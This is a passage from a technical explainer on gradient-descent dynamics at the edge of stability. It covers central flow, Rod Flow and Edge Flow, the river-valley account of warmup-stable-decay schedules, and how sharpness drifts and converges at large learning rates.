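The details of the cycle depend heavily on how large the oscillation is when the sharpness crosses the threshold. Cohen, Damian and colleagues avoid this difficulty by following only the average path of the weights, which they call the central flow. With one direction at the threshold, and time t measured in steps, it is

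dw/dt = −η[∇L(w) + (σ²/2)∇S(w)]

where σ² is the variance of the oscillation. To find σ², they require the sharpness to stay exactly at 2/η, which gives

σ² = −2(∇L·∇S)/‖∇S‖² = 2α/β

The four-stage cycle gives the same value. Over a complete cycle, the sharpness returns to where it started, so α − βx²/2 must average to zero. The average of x² is therefore 2α/β, whatever the shape of the cycle.

If we substitute this variance into the equation for the weights, it becomes

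dw/dt = −η[∇L − (∇L·∇S/‖∇S‖²)∇S]

The expression in brackets is the gradient with its component along ∇S removed. The weights still move downhill, but only in directions that leave the sharpness unchanged. They slide along the boundary of the stable region, the set of weights whose sharpness is at most 2/η. If gradient flow would lower the sharpness, the central flow follows it back inside the region.

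When several directions are at the threshold, a covariance matrix replaces σ². Cohen, Damian and colleagues require that no eigenvalue of the Hessian rises above 2/η, that the weights oscillate only along directions whose curvature equals 2/η, and that no variance is negative. These conditions determine the covariance matrix uniquely.

The central flow also explains how the loss can fall over a long run while often rising from one step to the next. The loss on the central flow never rises, and the short-term rises come from the oscillation around it. The average loss during the oscillation is the loss on the central flow plus σ²/η. Removing part of the gradient slows the descent. If the angle between the downhill direction and ∇S is 60°, for example, the loss on the central flow falls three quarters as fast as it would under gradient flow at the same point.

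A larger learning rate η therefore moves the weights faster along their path and also changes the path, because it shrinks the stable region.

### How well the central flow predicts training

Cohen, Damian and colleagues trained a vision Transformer on part of CIFAR-10 with squared error and η = 0.01. The sharpness reached the threshold of 200 near step 2,900, and a second eigenvalue reached it near step 3,600. From the first crossing on, gradient flow moved steadily away from the weights of gradient descent, while the central flow stayed close to them. The central flow also predicted the variance of the oscillation in each direction, even when three eigenvalues were at the threshold later in the run and the oscillation looked erratic.

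Just after the first crossing, gradient flow briefly approximated gradient descent better than the central flow did. This is because the central flow starts to limit the sharpness immediately, while gradient descent does so only once the oscillation has grown.

They found similar agreement in six types of network, on image recognition and a synthetic sorting task. The central flow was less accurate at larger learning rates, after very large spikes, and in networks with ReLU or other components that are not smooth. It was also generally less accurate with cross-entropy than with squared error. The derivation is heuristic, so the evidence for it comes from these experiments, which were limited to small networks and datasets because computing the flow takes a lot of computation. The flow applies only to full-batch training. It also assumes that training starts inside the stable region, so it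 describes how large steps hold the sharpness down but not how they lower a sharpness that starts above 2/η.

The same approach shows that limiting curvature can speed up some optimisers. RMSProp, essentially Adam without momentum, divides each weight's step by the typical size of its recent gradients, so oscillation in steep regions shortens the steps. When Cohen, Damian and colleagues removed the curvature-lowering term from RMSProp's central flow, the weights moved into sharper regions, took smaller steps and reduced the loss more slowly.

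### Rod Flow

The central flow averages away the cycle, so it cannot show the sharpness overshooting the threshold or the loss spike that follows. Two models from 2026 track how the size of the oscillation changes.

Regis and Chewi treat two successive positions of the weights as the ends of a rod. The midpoint moves according to the average of the gradients at the two ends. A second equation describes the rod's length and direction but not which end came first, so the change of sign at every step doesn't affect it.

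They test the model on the one-dimensional loss Sw²/2 − Qw⁴/4, where S and Q are positive. When S is slightly above 2/η, half the rod's length settles at

√((S − 2/η)/Q)

which is exactly the distance from the minimum in the period-two orbit of gradient descent. The central flow's formula for σ² gives no answer here. At the minimum the gradients of the loss and of the sharpness are both zero, so the formula becomes 0/0. Rod Flow can therefore describe a bounce whose size depends on the shape of the walls, as in the model of Ma and colleagues.

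On neural networks, Regis and Chewi started Rod Flow only after gradient descent had settled at the edge of stability. Rod Flow was then more accurate than the central flow for a convolutional network, and somewhat less accurate for a fully connected network and a Transformer. In *Edge Flow*, Marion (2026) started Rod Flow at the beginning of training, and the sharpness rose straight past the threshold, much as it does under gradient flow.

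Successive positions differ even when the weights are not oscillating. On a steady slope with gradient g, half the rod's length is η‖g‖/2. Before the oscillation begins, the rod's length comes mostly from this ordinary movement downhill, so the length does not start to grow exponentially when the sharpness crosses 2/η.

### Edge Flow

Marion's model separates the oscillation from ordinary progress. It follows the centre w̄, the direction of oscillation u and the size of the oscillation x:

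dw̄/dt = −½[∇L(w̄ + xu) + ∇L(w̄ − xu)]

du/dt = 2[Hu − (uᵀHu)u]

dx/dt = (S − 2/η)x

H and S are the Hessian and sharpness at the centre of the oscillation. One step of gradient descent corresponds to a time of η. The centre follows the average of the gradients at the two ends of the oscillation. The direction u turns towards the steepest direction, and the oscillation grows when the sharpness is above 2/η and shrinks when it is below.

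A larger x makes the average gradient push the centre towards lower sharpness, which brings S back down. This feedback keeps the sharpness near the threshold 2/η, though no equation forces it to stay there. Because x takes time to grow, the sharpness first overshoots the threshold and then oscillates around it with decreasing amplitude, as it does in gradient descent.

Marion tested Edge Flow on a convolutional network, a residual network and a vision Transformer, each with squared error and cross-entropy, using 1,000 images from four CIFAR-10 classes. Edge Flow followed gradient descent closely in all six cases and reproduced the overshoot. Marion also ran the central flow for the convolutional network with squared error. The average paths of Edge Flow and the central flow were closer to each other than either was to gradient descent, so the overshoot had little effect on the longer-term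 path on that network.

Each step of Edge Flow needs two gradients and one Hessian-vector product, which takes about as much compute as another gradient. At its coarsest setting, the model therefore takes about three times as much compute as gradient descent. Marion's main experiments used eight smaller steps for each step of gradient descent, which raises this to about 24 times. The central flow requires computing the leading eigenvectors and solving a constrained matrix problem at each step.

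In Edge Flow, Marion also has to choose a minimum size for x. Without it, x would shrink almost to zero during stable training, and the oscillation would then start far too late. The timing of the later oscillations depends on this minimum and on the number of smaller steps.

The model also suggests ways to reduce loss spikes. When Marion followed the centre with smaller steps but left the threshold at 2/η, the spike at the start of the edge of stability almost disappeared, while the sharpness still settled at the threshold. At η = 0.4, gradient descent on a small fully connected network diverged, but Edge Flow remained stable when each step was split into four smaller ones. This suggests that the loss spikes because the steps are too long for the sharp turn towards flatter regions, and that self-stabilisation can work without the spike.

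### How the models fit together

*Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* corrects Rod Flow's failure at the threshold and derives it together with the central flow from a single function. If w̄ is the midpoint of the rod and δ points from there to one end, the function is

½[L(w̄ + δ) + L(w̄ − δ)] − ‖δ‖²/η

In the corrected Rod Flow, w̄ moves to lower this function while δ moves to raise it. For a short rod along the steepest direction, the part that depends on δ is (S/2 − 1/η)‖δ‖². The rod therefore lengthens when S is above 2/η and shortens when S is below it, as in Edge Flow.

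The corrected Rod Flow averages out the change of sign at every step but keeps the slower cycle in the size of the oscillation. The central flow averages out that cycle too, leaving only the slow drift. *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026) describes how, when several eigenvalues are at the threshold, the central flow's oscillation spreads over all the corresponding directions, whereas the rod still points in almost a single direction. The difference in averaging explains this too, because two successive positions always lie on one line, and the spread appears only when we average over many steps as that line turns.

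## The slope account: the valley floor is not level

For most of a training run, the valley floor slopes, so the loss can still fall along the flat directions. Gradient descent moves down this slope even without noise or bouncing, and a larger learning rate makes it move faster. The noise and bouncing accounts instead describe a level floor, along which the weights drift as a side effect of moving across the valley. Because the floor usually slopes, much of the motion along flat directions may be ordinary training progress rather than movement toward flatter minima among equally good ones.

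### Travelling above the floor

In *A Walk with SGD*, Xing, Arpit and colleagues (2018) computed the loss on the whole training set at ten evenly spaced points between the weights before and after each training step. Their main example was a VGG-11 network trained on CIFAR-10 at a learning rate of 0.1, with 100 images per batch.

Along most steps, the loss fell and then rose again, so these steps crossed a valley. With full-batch gradient descent, successive gradients pointed in almost opposite directions after about 20 steps, while the lowest loss along each step fell smoothly. The weights were bouncing between the valley walls while moving along a floor that sloped downward. With SGD, successive gradients opposed each other less. After 40 steps, the weights were about 1.7 units from their starting point, compared with 1.4 for full-batch gradient descent.

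Xing and colleagues also measured how far above the floor the weights travelled, by subtracting the lowest loss along a step from the average loss at its two ends. The averages for VGG-11 were:

| Learning rate | Epoch 1 | Epoch 10 | Epoch 25 | Epoch 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0625 | 0.0199 | 0.0104 | 0.0025 |
| 0.05 | 0.0102 | 0.0050 | 0.0035 | 0.0011 |

Varying the learning rate changed this height but had little effect on the angle between successive gradients. Smaller batches made successive gradients point less directly against each other and moved the weights further. Xing and colleagues concluded that the learning rate controls the height and the batch size controls exploration.

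Under SGD, the measured valley floor also rose and fell. Xing and colleagues interpreted the rises as barriers and argued that large steps help by carrying the weights over them. The evidence for this is weak. The floor was measured at the lowest point along each step, which is not the bottom of the valley in every direction, so some of the rises may come from jitter in other steep directions. If the barriers were real, SGD with a small learning rate should also have had to cross them, but the researchers found that it rarely did.

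Moving the weights further does not necessarily improve the model. In one experiment, adding noise of equal strength in every direction to full-batch gradient descent made the weights travel much further, but the training loss got stuck and accuracy on new images fell.

### The river-valley model

In *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates*, Wen, Li and colleagues (2025) proposed a simpler valley whose floor, which they call a river, descends steadily. The river is a curve in weight space where the gradient is parallel to the Hessian eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue. At each point on it, the loss therefore slopes only in the flattest direction, and the other D − 1 directions lead up the hillsides.

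The model's main assumptions are that, in the region around the river, the hillsides are much more curved than the river, the river changes direction slowly, and the gradient is never zero. The last assumption distinguishes a river from a manifold of minima, where gradient flow would stop.

The loss then splits into the river loss, which is the loss at the corresponding point on the river, and the hill loss, which is the extra loss from being above the river. Wen and colleagues proved that after t steps, full-batch gradient descent has travelled about as far down the river as gradient flow would in time ηt. They also analysed SGD on a straight river, with noise of variance σ² in every hillside direction and none along the river. Progress is again about ηt, but the noise adds a hill loss proportional to (D − 1)ησ². Raising the learning rate therefore speeds up the descent but also increases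 the hill loss.

Their proof for full-batch gradient descent required very small learning rates, below γ/(2γₘₐₓ²), where γ is a lower bound on the hillside curvatures and γₘₐₓ is an upper bound. *Towards Understanding Momentum Acceleration in River-Valley Loss Landscape* (Lu, Bian and colleagues, 2026) raised the limit to about 2/γₘₐₓ, the usual stability condition. If γₘₐₓ is 200 times γ, the new limit is 800 times higher. Below the new limit, gradient descent that starts on the river stays close to it, so fast descent doesn't require noise or lasting oscillation.

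Lu and colleagues also found that momentum hardly changes the speed along the river at a given learning rate. It helps mainly by keeping training stable at larger rates. In their version, which multiplies each new gradient by 1 − β, momentum raises the largest stable learning rate by a factor of about (1 + β)/(1 − β), or 19 at β = 0.9. They tested this with SGD on a language model with about 20 million weights. At η = 1, training diverged without momentum but succeeded with β = 0.9 or 0.95. At η = 0.1, changing β from 0.9 to 0.95 made little difference to the final loss.

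### A worked example

Consider a valley with one flat direction x and one steep direction y:

L(x, y) = 50y² − 0.01x

The river is the line y = 0, and the loss on it falls as x increases. The curvature across the valley is 100 everywhere, so gradient descent is stable for learning rates below 0.02. If the gradient in y has a random error ξ with mean zero and variance σ², one step gives

x(next) = x + 0.01η

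y(next) = (1 − 100η)y − ηξ

After t steps, x has increased by 0.01ηt and the river loss has fallen by 0.0001ηt. The noise has no effect on either.

Across the valley, the variance of y settles as in the noise account, here at ησ²/(200 − 10,000η). The average hill loss is 50 times this variance, or

ησ²/(4 − 200η)

For small learning rates this is about ησ²/4, which doesn't depend on the curvature because steeper walls confine the weights more tightly. Wen and colleagues state their general theorem with a constant of ½ instead of ¼. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) also obtain ¼ for a parabola in *Neural Thermodynamic Laws for Large Language Model Training*.

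With σ = 2, starting from x = 0, the averages after 10,000 steps are:

| Learning rate η | Distance x | River loss | Hill loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.1 | −0.001 | 0.0011 | 0.0001 |
| 0.005 | 0.5 | −0.005 | 0.0067 | 0.0017 |
| 0.01 | 1.0 | −0.010 | 0.0200 | 0.0100 |

The run with the highest total loss has made the most progress. Cutting the learning rate to 0.0001 for another 300 steps would reveal this progress. The weights would barely move along the river, but y would shrink by 1% per step, apart from a little new noise. The total loss of the fastest run would fall from 0.010 to about −0.0099, while the slowest run would end at about −0.0009.

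We could not have used the low rate from the beginning. At η = 0.0001, reaching x = 1 would take a million steps.

### Warmup-stable-decay schedules

Most language-model training changes the learning rate during the run. A cosine schedule lowers it gradually from its peak, following half a cosine wave, so the rate at every step depends on the planned length of training. A warmup-stable-decay (WSD) schedule raises the rate from near zero to its peak during warmup, holds it there during the stable phase, and lowers it quickly during the decay phase at the end. Wen and colleagues used about 10% of the run for decay.

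The stable phase can continue as long as there is data and computing power. To get a finished model at any point, one can save a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, and run a decay phase from it while the original run continues at the peak rate.

WSD produces an unusual loss curve. During the stable phase the loss falls slowly and stays above that of a cosine run, but during decay it drops sharply, often to a lower final value. The river-valley model explains both parts. The high rate carries the weights quickly downstream while keeping the hill loss large, and decay then removes most of the hill loss. (Ma and colleagues had instead explained the benefit of a late cut in the learning rate with two valleys that cross.)

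On this view, the loss at a high learning rate is a poor measure of progress. Lowering the rate early, when the loss levels off, reduces the loss immediately but slows movement down the valley floor.

The ideal decay is neither instant nor very slow. A sudden cut to zero would freeze the weights on the hillside, while a slow decay leaves the noise high for longer than necessary. For a parabola with curvature γ, Wen and colleagues showed that the hill loss falls fastest if the rate drops immediately to η/2 and then follows

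η/(2 + γηk)

where k is the number of steps since decay began. Real valleys have many different curvatures, so no single schedule of this form is ideal for all of them.

### Tests in language models

Wen and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights on web text at a constant learning rate. They measured the loss along the straight line between the checkpoints at 20 billion and 25 billion tokens. The loss fell and then rose, as it would across a valley. They also restarted from the first checkpoint and lowered the learning rate over 5 billion tokens. The loss fell all the way along the straight line from that checkpoint to the end of this decay.

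In another test, they ran a decay phase from each of two constant-rate checkpoints. The loss varied much less between the two decayed models than between a checkpoint and its own decayed version. We would expect this if decay moves the weights down the hillside and further training at the high rate moves them along the river.

Since the weights also move downstream during decay, Wen and colleagues proposed continuing from the decayed model instead of returning to the earlier checkpoint. They tested this variant, WSD-S, on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion weights, with decay phases ending at 50, 100 and 200 billion tokens. A single WSD-S run came within 0.006 of the loss from a separate cosine run at each length.

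Their most direct evidence that models with similar losses can have made different amounts of progress comes from training 0.6-billion-weight models. After 50 billion tokens, WSD-S and a cosine schedule gave similar losses. They then trained both models on another 50 billion tokens, and the one that had started with WSD-S reached a lower loss whichever schedule they used next. Using WSD-S in both halves gave a final loss 0.04 lower than using a cosine schedule in both.

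Much of this gap may come from the choice of peak rate. A cosine schedule averages only about half its peak, so the river-valley model predicts less progress from the same peak. On another dataset, Wen and colleagues compared the two schedules at four peak rates, again with two decay phases in each run:

| Peak learning rate | Repeated cosine | WSD-S |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 2.547 | 2.527 |
| 0.001 | 2.519 | 2.509 |
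| 0.002 | 2.497 | 2.496 |
| 0.004 | 2.501 | 2.511 |

When each schedule uses its best learning rate, the losses differ by only 0.001. This is consistent with the river-valley model, but it weakens the case that WSD-S is better.

Liu and colleagues tested the predicted relation between learning rate and hill loss. They trained a small GPT-2 model for 10,000 steps with Adam, lowering the learning rate from 0.0006 to a different final value η_f in each run. For the larger final rates, the validation loss followed 3.145 + 110η_f, so ending at 0.0005 instead of 0.0002 raised the loss by about 0.033. The loss rose again when the final rate was below about 0.00005. They attribute this to the learning rate decaying too fast for the jitter to die away.

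Averaging the weights over many steps should also reduce the hill loss, because displacements on opposite sides of the river cancel. In *Through the River*, Song, Baek and colleagues (2025) tested this on a 124-million-weight model by comparing AdamW, the version of Adam most common in language-model training, with Schedule-Free AdamW, which has a form of averaging built in. A short decay phase lowered the AdamW model's loss sharply but barely changed the Schedule-Free model's, although decay did help the Schedule-Free model when its momentum settings were poorly chosen. Song and colleagues conclude that the well-tuned Schedule-Free model was already following the river.

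### Where the valley might come from

Wen and colleagues suggest that the valley shape comes from differences in how predictable the next token is. Their toy dataset consists of cities and the names of their residents, and the model has to learn the distribution of names in each city. At the minimum, the trace of the Hessian for one city's loss is

1 − Σpⱼ²

where pⱼ is the share of residents with name j. If two names have shares of 0.9 and 0.1, this is 0.18. If three names have shares of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, it is 0.66. The predictable city therefore has a flatter loss, and learning it corresponds to moving along the river. Unpredictable cities form the hillsides, where large steps keep overshooting the correct probabilities.

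They then fine-tuned a 0.1-billion-weight GPT-2 model on such sentences. Decay helped more for cities with less predictable names, although the correlation was moderate (0.388). On the predictable cities, the model trained at a constant rate had the lower average loss, even though its overall loss was higher.

Differences between tokens cannot be the only source of river valleys. In *Universal Dynamics of Warmup Stable Decay*, Belloni, Noci and Orvieto (2026) repeated the line tests on a 160-million-weight language model and on an image network with only 334,000 weights. In both, the loss had the same valley shape between stable-phase checkpoints and the same steady fall during decay. The pattern is therefore not specific to language, though images may also differ in how predictable their labels are.

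### Does the sudden drop require a river?

A simpler explanation for the drop comes from the theory of convex losses, which have no separate valleys and whose local minima are all global. *The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling* (Schaipp, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) calculates an upper bound on the loss of SGD for convex functions under WSD and cosine schedules. The resulting curves closely resembled the validation loss of a 210-million-weight language model, including the sudden drop. The drop was clear only under the assumption that the gradients do not shrink to zero.

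The loss |y| has no river, or flat direction, along which to make hidden progress, yet lowering the learning rate η still lowers the loss. The slope has size 1 on both sides of the minimum, however close the weight gets, so gradient descent with a fixed η ends up jumping back and forth across the minimum, with an average loss of η/2.

Belloni and colleagues found some support for this explanation. At nearly every point they tested, the downhill direction pointed at least partly towards the final weights, as it would on a convex loss. The two explanations are compatible, since the worked example above is also convex. On their own, therefore, the drop and the line tests are weak evidence for a river.

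Belloni and colleagues found that late in the stable phase, the weights moved mainly in directions with less curvature than those they followed early in decay. The loss plots in *Training Dynamics of the Cooldown Stage in Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rate Scheduler* (2025) support the river picture, but mainly for the start of decay. The valley becomes less pronounced midway through decay, and only a basin remains at the end.

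### Slope and flatness can pull in opposite directions

In the worked example, gradient descent follows the same line at every learning rate, at a speed proportional to η. The slope therefore explains why larger steps take the weights further, but not why they would move toward flatter regions. That requires the curvature to change along the valley floor.

Liu and colleagues analyse this case with the loss c(x) + a(x)y²/2, where c is the river loss and a is the curvature across the valley. Averaging over the jitter in y, the weights move along the river by

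−η[c′ + (ησ²/4)(a′/a)]

per step. The first term is ordinary descent. The second is the drift towards lower curvature from the noise account, for noise of constant strength. Over a fixed training time ηt, descent contributes the same amount at any learning rate, while the contribution of the noise grows with η. Only the noise term can therefore make the learning rate affect the route as well as the speed.

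A toy loss from Song and colleagues shows how the two terms can conflict. It adds a gentle slope to the two-weight example from earlier sections:

(xy − 1)²/2 + ln(1 + e^(−x))

The river is close to the curve xy = 1, and the loss on it falls as x increases. But the sharpness there is about x² + y², so beyond x = 1 it rises as the weights move down the river. Adding label noise with δ = 0.5 pushes the weights back towards balance. By the drift formulas, the two effects cancel near x = 7 for η = 0.001, where the sharpness is about 49, and near x = 5 for η = 0.01, where it is about 25. The larger learning rate gives a flatter end point, but also a higher loss on the river.

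Liu and colleagues looked for this conflict in a small GPT-2 model. They trained it at stable rates of 0.0003, 0.0006 and 0.0012, ending every run at 0.0006, and plotted the loss against the sum of the learning rates over all steps. The three curves nearly coincided, as they would if ordinary descent dominated. For the same sum, smaller rates gave slightly lower losses. Liu and colleagues infer that the valley narrows a little downstream, so noise weakly opposes the descent. Their runs covered only early training, and they suggest the effect could grow later.

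Other measurements confirm that curvature changes during language-model training, though not always in the same direction. In *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained models with 93 million and 170 million weights. After a jump at the first update, sharpness fell rapidly, the opposite of progressive sharpening. They argue that this is why training needs warmup, since a high learning rate would be unstable before the sharpness has fallen. Later in training, batches of 0.49 million tokens led to wider valleys than batches of 7.8 million. In their theory, this happens because gradient noise favours wider valleys, though it also leaves the loss higher. In Belloni and colleagues' experiments, sharpness rose again as the learning rate decayed.

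## Whether the motion ever stops

Full-batch gradient descent can generally settle at a minimum only if the sharpness there is at most 2/η. If such a minimum is within reach, the drift towards lower sharpness can carry the weights there and then end. If all the minima within reach are sharper than 2/η, the weights generally keep moving.

### Update rules that make every minimum unstable

The first proofs that gradient descent without sampling noise follows a path of falling sharpness along the manifold used update rules that cannot settle anywhere. *Understanding Gradient Descent on Edge of Stability in Deep Learning* (Arora, Li and Panigrahi, 2022) analysed two such rules. Normalised gradient descent divides the gradient by its length, so every step has length η, however close the weights are to a minimum. The other rule applies gradient descent to √L, where L is zero at its minima. Across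 the valley, √L is shaped like |y| instead of y², so its slope does not shrink near the minimum and the weights keep overshooting.

In a quadratic bowl, normalised gradient descent ends up jumping back and forth along the steepest direction. It lands at a distance Cη on one side of the minimum and (1 − C)η on the other, for some C between 0 and 1.

On a manifold of minima, these jumps produce a drift. At a distance h from the manifold, the gradient has a length of about S|h|, where S is the sharpness. As in self-stabilisation, it also has a small component (h²/2)∇S towards higher sharpness. Dividing by the length and multiplying by η gives a drift of size (η|h|/2)‖∇S‖/S. The distance |h| averages η/2, whatever C is, so on average the weights move by

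−(η²/4) ∇ᴛ log S

per step, where ∇ᴛ is again the part of the gradient along the manifold. For gradient descent on √L, the drift is −(η²/8) ∇ᴛ S.

Arora and colleagues proved that for small η, both rules first follow gradient flow to the manifold, which takes on the order of 1/η steps. They then follow the path of falling sharpness for on the order of 1/η² steps, the same timescale as for label noise. In one of their examples, the loss is (1 + x²)y². Its minima form the line y = 0, where the sharpness is 2(1 + x²). By the drift formula, normalised gradient descent with η = 0.01 needs about 56,000 steps to move from x = 1 to x = 0.1. Near the flattest point, x = 0, the drift fades, but each step still has length 0.01.

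The proof assumes a smooth loss, a constant number of steep directions along the manifold, and a single largest eigenvalue. It also requires the weights to start the second phase at a suitable distance from the manifold along the steepest direction. It relies on occasional random noise of order η¹⁰⁰ to keep the weights from getting stuck at an unstable equilibrium. Arora and colleagues suspect this noise is unnecessary and did not use it in their experiments.

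One experiment trained a one-hidden-layer network on 1,000 handwritten digits until the loss was about 0.001. Training then continued from the same weights in two separate runs, one using normalised gradient descent and the other directly descending the sharpness along the manifold. The two runs had nearly the same sharpness, test loss and test accuracy throughout, and their weights stayed close together. In a VGG-16 network trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, both update rules lowered the sharpness, and the gradient became almost parallel to the direction of highest curvature.

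### Normalisation layers and weight decay

*Understanding the Generalization Benefit of Normalization Layers* (Lyu, Li and Arora, 2022) proved a similar result for a more common method, full-batch gradient descent with a fixed learning rate and weight decay. The result applies to networks with normalisation layers, which rescale the network's internal signals. If every weight feeds into such a layer, multiplying all the weights by a positive constant doesn't change the outputs, which depend only on the direction of the weight vector.

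The length of the weight vector still affects training. Doubling it halves the gradient and divides the sharpness by four. The direction therefore moves as if the learning rate were about η/‖w‖², which Lyu and colleagues call the effective learning rate. They call the sharpness measured after scaling the weights to length 1 the spherical sharpness.

Near a minimum the gradient is tiny, so gradient steps barely offset the shrinking of the weights by weight decay. With weight decay of strength λ, the effective learning rate rises by a fraction of about 2ηλ per step. Eventually it exceeds 2 divided by the spherical sharpness, and the direction of the weight vector starts to oscillate. The gradient is always perpendicular to the weight vector, so each oscillation lengthens the vector and lowers the effective learning rate. The oscillation grows and shrinks periodically but does not die out.

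We can estimate its average size. At the threshold, a displacement h in the direction lowers the effective learning rate by a fraction of about 4h² per step. If this balances the rise of 2ηλ from weight decay, h² averages about ηλ/2. The resulting drift is

−(ηλ/2) ∇ᴛ log S

per step, where S is now the spherical sharpness. The exact formula of Lyu and colleagues agrees with this where the sharpness changes gently along the manifold, and gives a slower drift where it changes steeply. They proved that for small ηλ, training follows this path for on the order of 1/(ηλ) steps. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, for example, that is about 20,000 steps.

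No minimum of such a network stays stable for long, even at a very small learning rate, because weight decay keeps raising the effective learning rate until the minimum becomes unstable. But under gradient flow, weight decay only affects how fast the direction of the weights changes, so the direction can settle at any exact fit.

Lyu and colleagues demonstrated the difference on linear regression with batch normalisation. The training loss fell to about 10⁻¹⁴ within 1,000 steps, which looks like complete convergence. Then the weights began bouncing, and the training loss rose to around 10⁻⁴. The test loss fell from 0.26 to 0.16 as the weights approached the flattest solution. For this model, they proved that following the path of falling sharpness from any point on the manifold leads to the exact fit with the smallest coefficients.

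In a VGG-11 network trained on CIFAR-10, the drift continued long after the network had fitted its training data. The network reached 100% training accuracy after about 680 steps, but its spherical sharpness kept falling for about 46,000 more. Test accuracy rose from 69.1% to 72.0% over the same period. Training then became unstable, and test accuracy later reached 84.3%. The theory of slow drift does not explain this larger gain.

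The theorem again assumes a smooth loss and a single largest eigenvalue. It also assumes that training starts close to the manifold, with the effective learning rate near the threshold and a small random displacement. Without the displacement, the weights would shrink but never change direction.

### Three regimes at a fixed threshold

Without normalisation and weight decay, the threshold stays at 2/η. *Convergence Rates for Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (MacDonald, Min and colleagues, 2025) analyses this case near the flattest minimum of a squared-error loss with a single output and a single training example. *Dynamics of Gradient Descent with Large Step Size* (MacDonald and Vidal, 2026) extends the results to any number of outputs and examples, and corrects a flawed step in the earlier proof.

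They describe the weights by a position x on the manifold and a displacement y along the steepest direction. In suitable coordinates, and leaving out smaller terms, one step of gradient descent gives

x(next) = x − (ηy²/2c) ∇ᴛ S(x)

y(next) = (1 − ηS(x))y + y³

The positive number c depends on the shape of the valley and comes from scaling y so that the coefficient of y³ is 1. The first equation is gradient descent on the sharpness along the manifold, with a step size proportional to the square of the bounce. Displacements along the less steep directions across the valley shrink.

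The second equation has a flip bifurcation at ηS = 2. As ηS rises past 2, the multiplier 1 − ηS falls below −1, the point y = 0 becomes unstable, and a stable period-two orbit appears around it. Setting y(next) = −y gives y² = ηS − 2, which determines the orbit's size.

The long-run behaviour depends on S*, the sharpness of the flattest minima:

- **η below 2/S\*.** If the weights start next to a minimum that is too sharp, they bounce and drift until the sharpness falls below 2/η. The bounce then shrinks exponentially, and the weights stop before reaching the flattest minima (unless their position on the manifold was already among them).
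- **η equal to 2/S\*.** The weights approach the flattest minima, but their distance shrinks only as t^(−1/2), where t is the number of steps. Reducing it by a factor of ten takes a hundred times as many steps.
- **η slightly above 2/S\*.** The position along the manifold converges exponentially to the flattest minima, but the weights bounce across them forever.

The total drift depends on the sum of y² over all steps. Below the critical learning rate, y² shrinks exponentially, so the sum is finite and the drift stops before the weights reach the endpoint. At the critical rate, y² shrinks in proportion to 1/t, which is just slowly enough for the sum to grow without limit and the weights to approach the endpoint.

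In all three regimes, the net movement along the manifold ends, although above the critical rate the weights never settle at a point.

MacDonald and Vidal show that their theory covers matrix factorisation with several layers, if the target matrix has full rank and a single largest singular value, and no layer is narrower than the output. The flattest minima then form a manifold of their own. For example, factorising a 2-by-2 matrix into two layers takes eight weights. The exact fits form a four-dimensional manifold, and the flattest of them form a two-dimensional one. At the flattest minima, the layers share the largest singular value equally but have some freedom in how they share the rest. Sharpness is constant across these minima, so the drift does not continue among them, and the starting point affects where the weights end up.

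### The two-weight example

For the loss (xy − 1)²/2, the flattest minimum with positive weights is (1, 1), where the sharpness is 2. The critical learning rate is therefore 1. The run at η = 0.6 from the section on small steps is below it:

| Learning rate η | Threshold 2/η | Bounce | Long-run position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 3.33 | Dies away exponentially | A minimum with sharpness 3.15 |
| 1 | 2 | Shrinks as t^(−1/2) | (1, 1), with sharpness 2 |
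| 1.1 | 1.82 | Permanent | Jumps between x = y ≈ 1.116 and x = y ≈ 0.815 |

Suppose η = 1 and the weights start near (1, 1) but are slightly unequal. Expanding the update rule around (1, 1) shows that when the number of steps t is large, the size of the error xy − 1 and the difference between the weights are both about 0.7/√t. Both are still about 0.007 after 10,000 steps.

Above the critical rate, we can find the bounce exactly. If the weights are equal and jump between a and b, the update rule requires

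ab = 1/η and a² + b² = 1 + 1/η

which gives 1.116 and 0.815 for η = 1.1. Near this orbit, the identity for the imbalance D = x² − y² means that D is multiplied by 3 − 2η every two steps, so the weights become equal quickly. The loss, however, alternates between 0.030 and 0.057 and never reaches zero.

Lowering η to 0.9 at this stage would let the weights settle at (1, 1). A run that started at 0.9 from an unbalanced minimum would instead stop at a sharpness somewhat above 2. In this example, a learning rate too large for convergence therefore helps find the flattest minimum, if it is lowered later.

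### Convergence away from the flattest minima

The theorems of MacDonald and Vidal apply only near the flattest minima, and most training runs may never get there. *A Bifurcation Theory Framework for Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (Gan, 2026) separates the motion in the same way for general smooth losses, including at minima that are not the flattest. If the learning rate is exactly at the threshold for such a minimum, gradient descent started nearby converges to a point on the manifold, provided that the bounce is stable and the sharpness has a nonzero slope along the manifold, so that flatter minima lie close by.

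For the losses of the form l(xy) discussed earlier, Gan also calculates how far below 2/η the final sharpness is. The gap is roughly proportional to η, so it is very small when η is small. Ordinary gradient descent with large steps can therefore stop at a point, and it tends to do so soon after the sharpness falls below 2/η.

### Longer cycles and chaos

At still larger learning rates, the period-two orbit becomes unstable. In the two-weight example with equal weights, this happens at η = √5 − 1, or about 1.236. The weights then repeat every four steps, and further increases in η double the period again. *Universal Sharpness Dynamics in Neural Network Training* (Kalra, He and Barkeshli, 2023) found this period-doubling route to chaos in a two-layer linear network trained on one example.

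*From Stability to Chaos* (2023) divides gradient descent on a quadratic regression problem into five phases, using a parameter a that grows with the step size:

| Parameter a | Behaviour from almost every start |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.83 | The error shrinks at every step |
| 0.83 to 1 | The error converges to zero after temporary rises |
| Above 1, up to a further limit | The error settles into a repeating cycle |
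| From that limit to 2 | The system is chaotic but the error stays bounded |
| Above 2 | The error grows without limit |

In the two-weight example with equal weights, η plays a similar role, and almost every run diverges above 2.

"Chaotic" here means that the system has irregular orbits that never settle into a cycle. A typical run may still settle into a stable cycle if one exists, so a learning rate in the chaotic range does not guarantee an irregular path.

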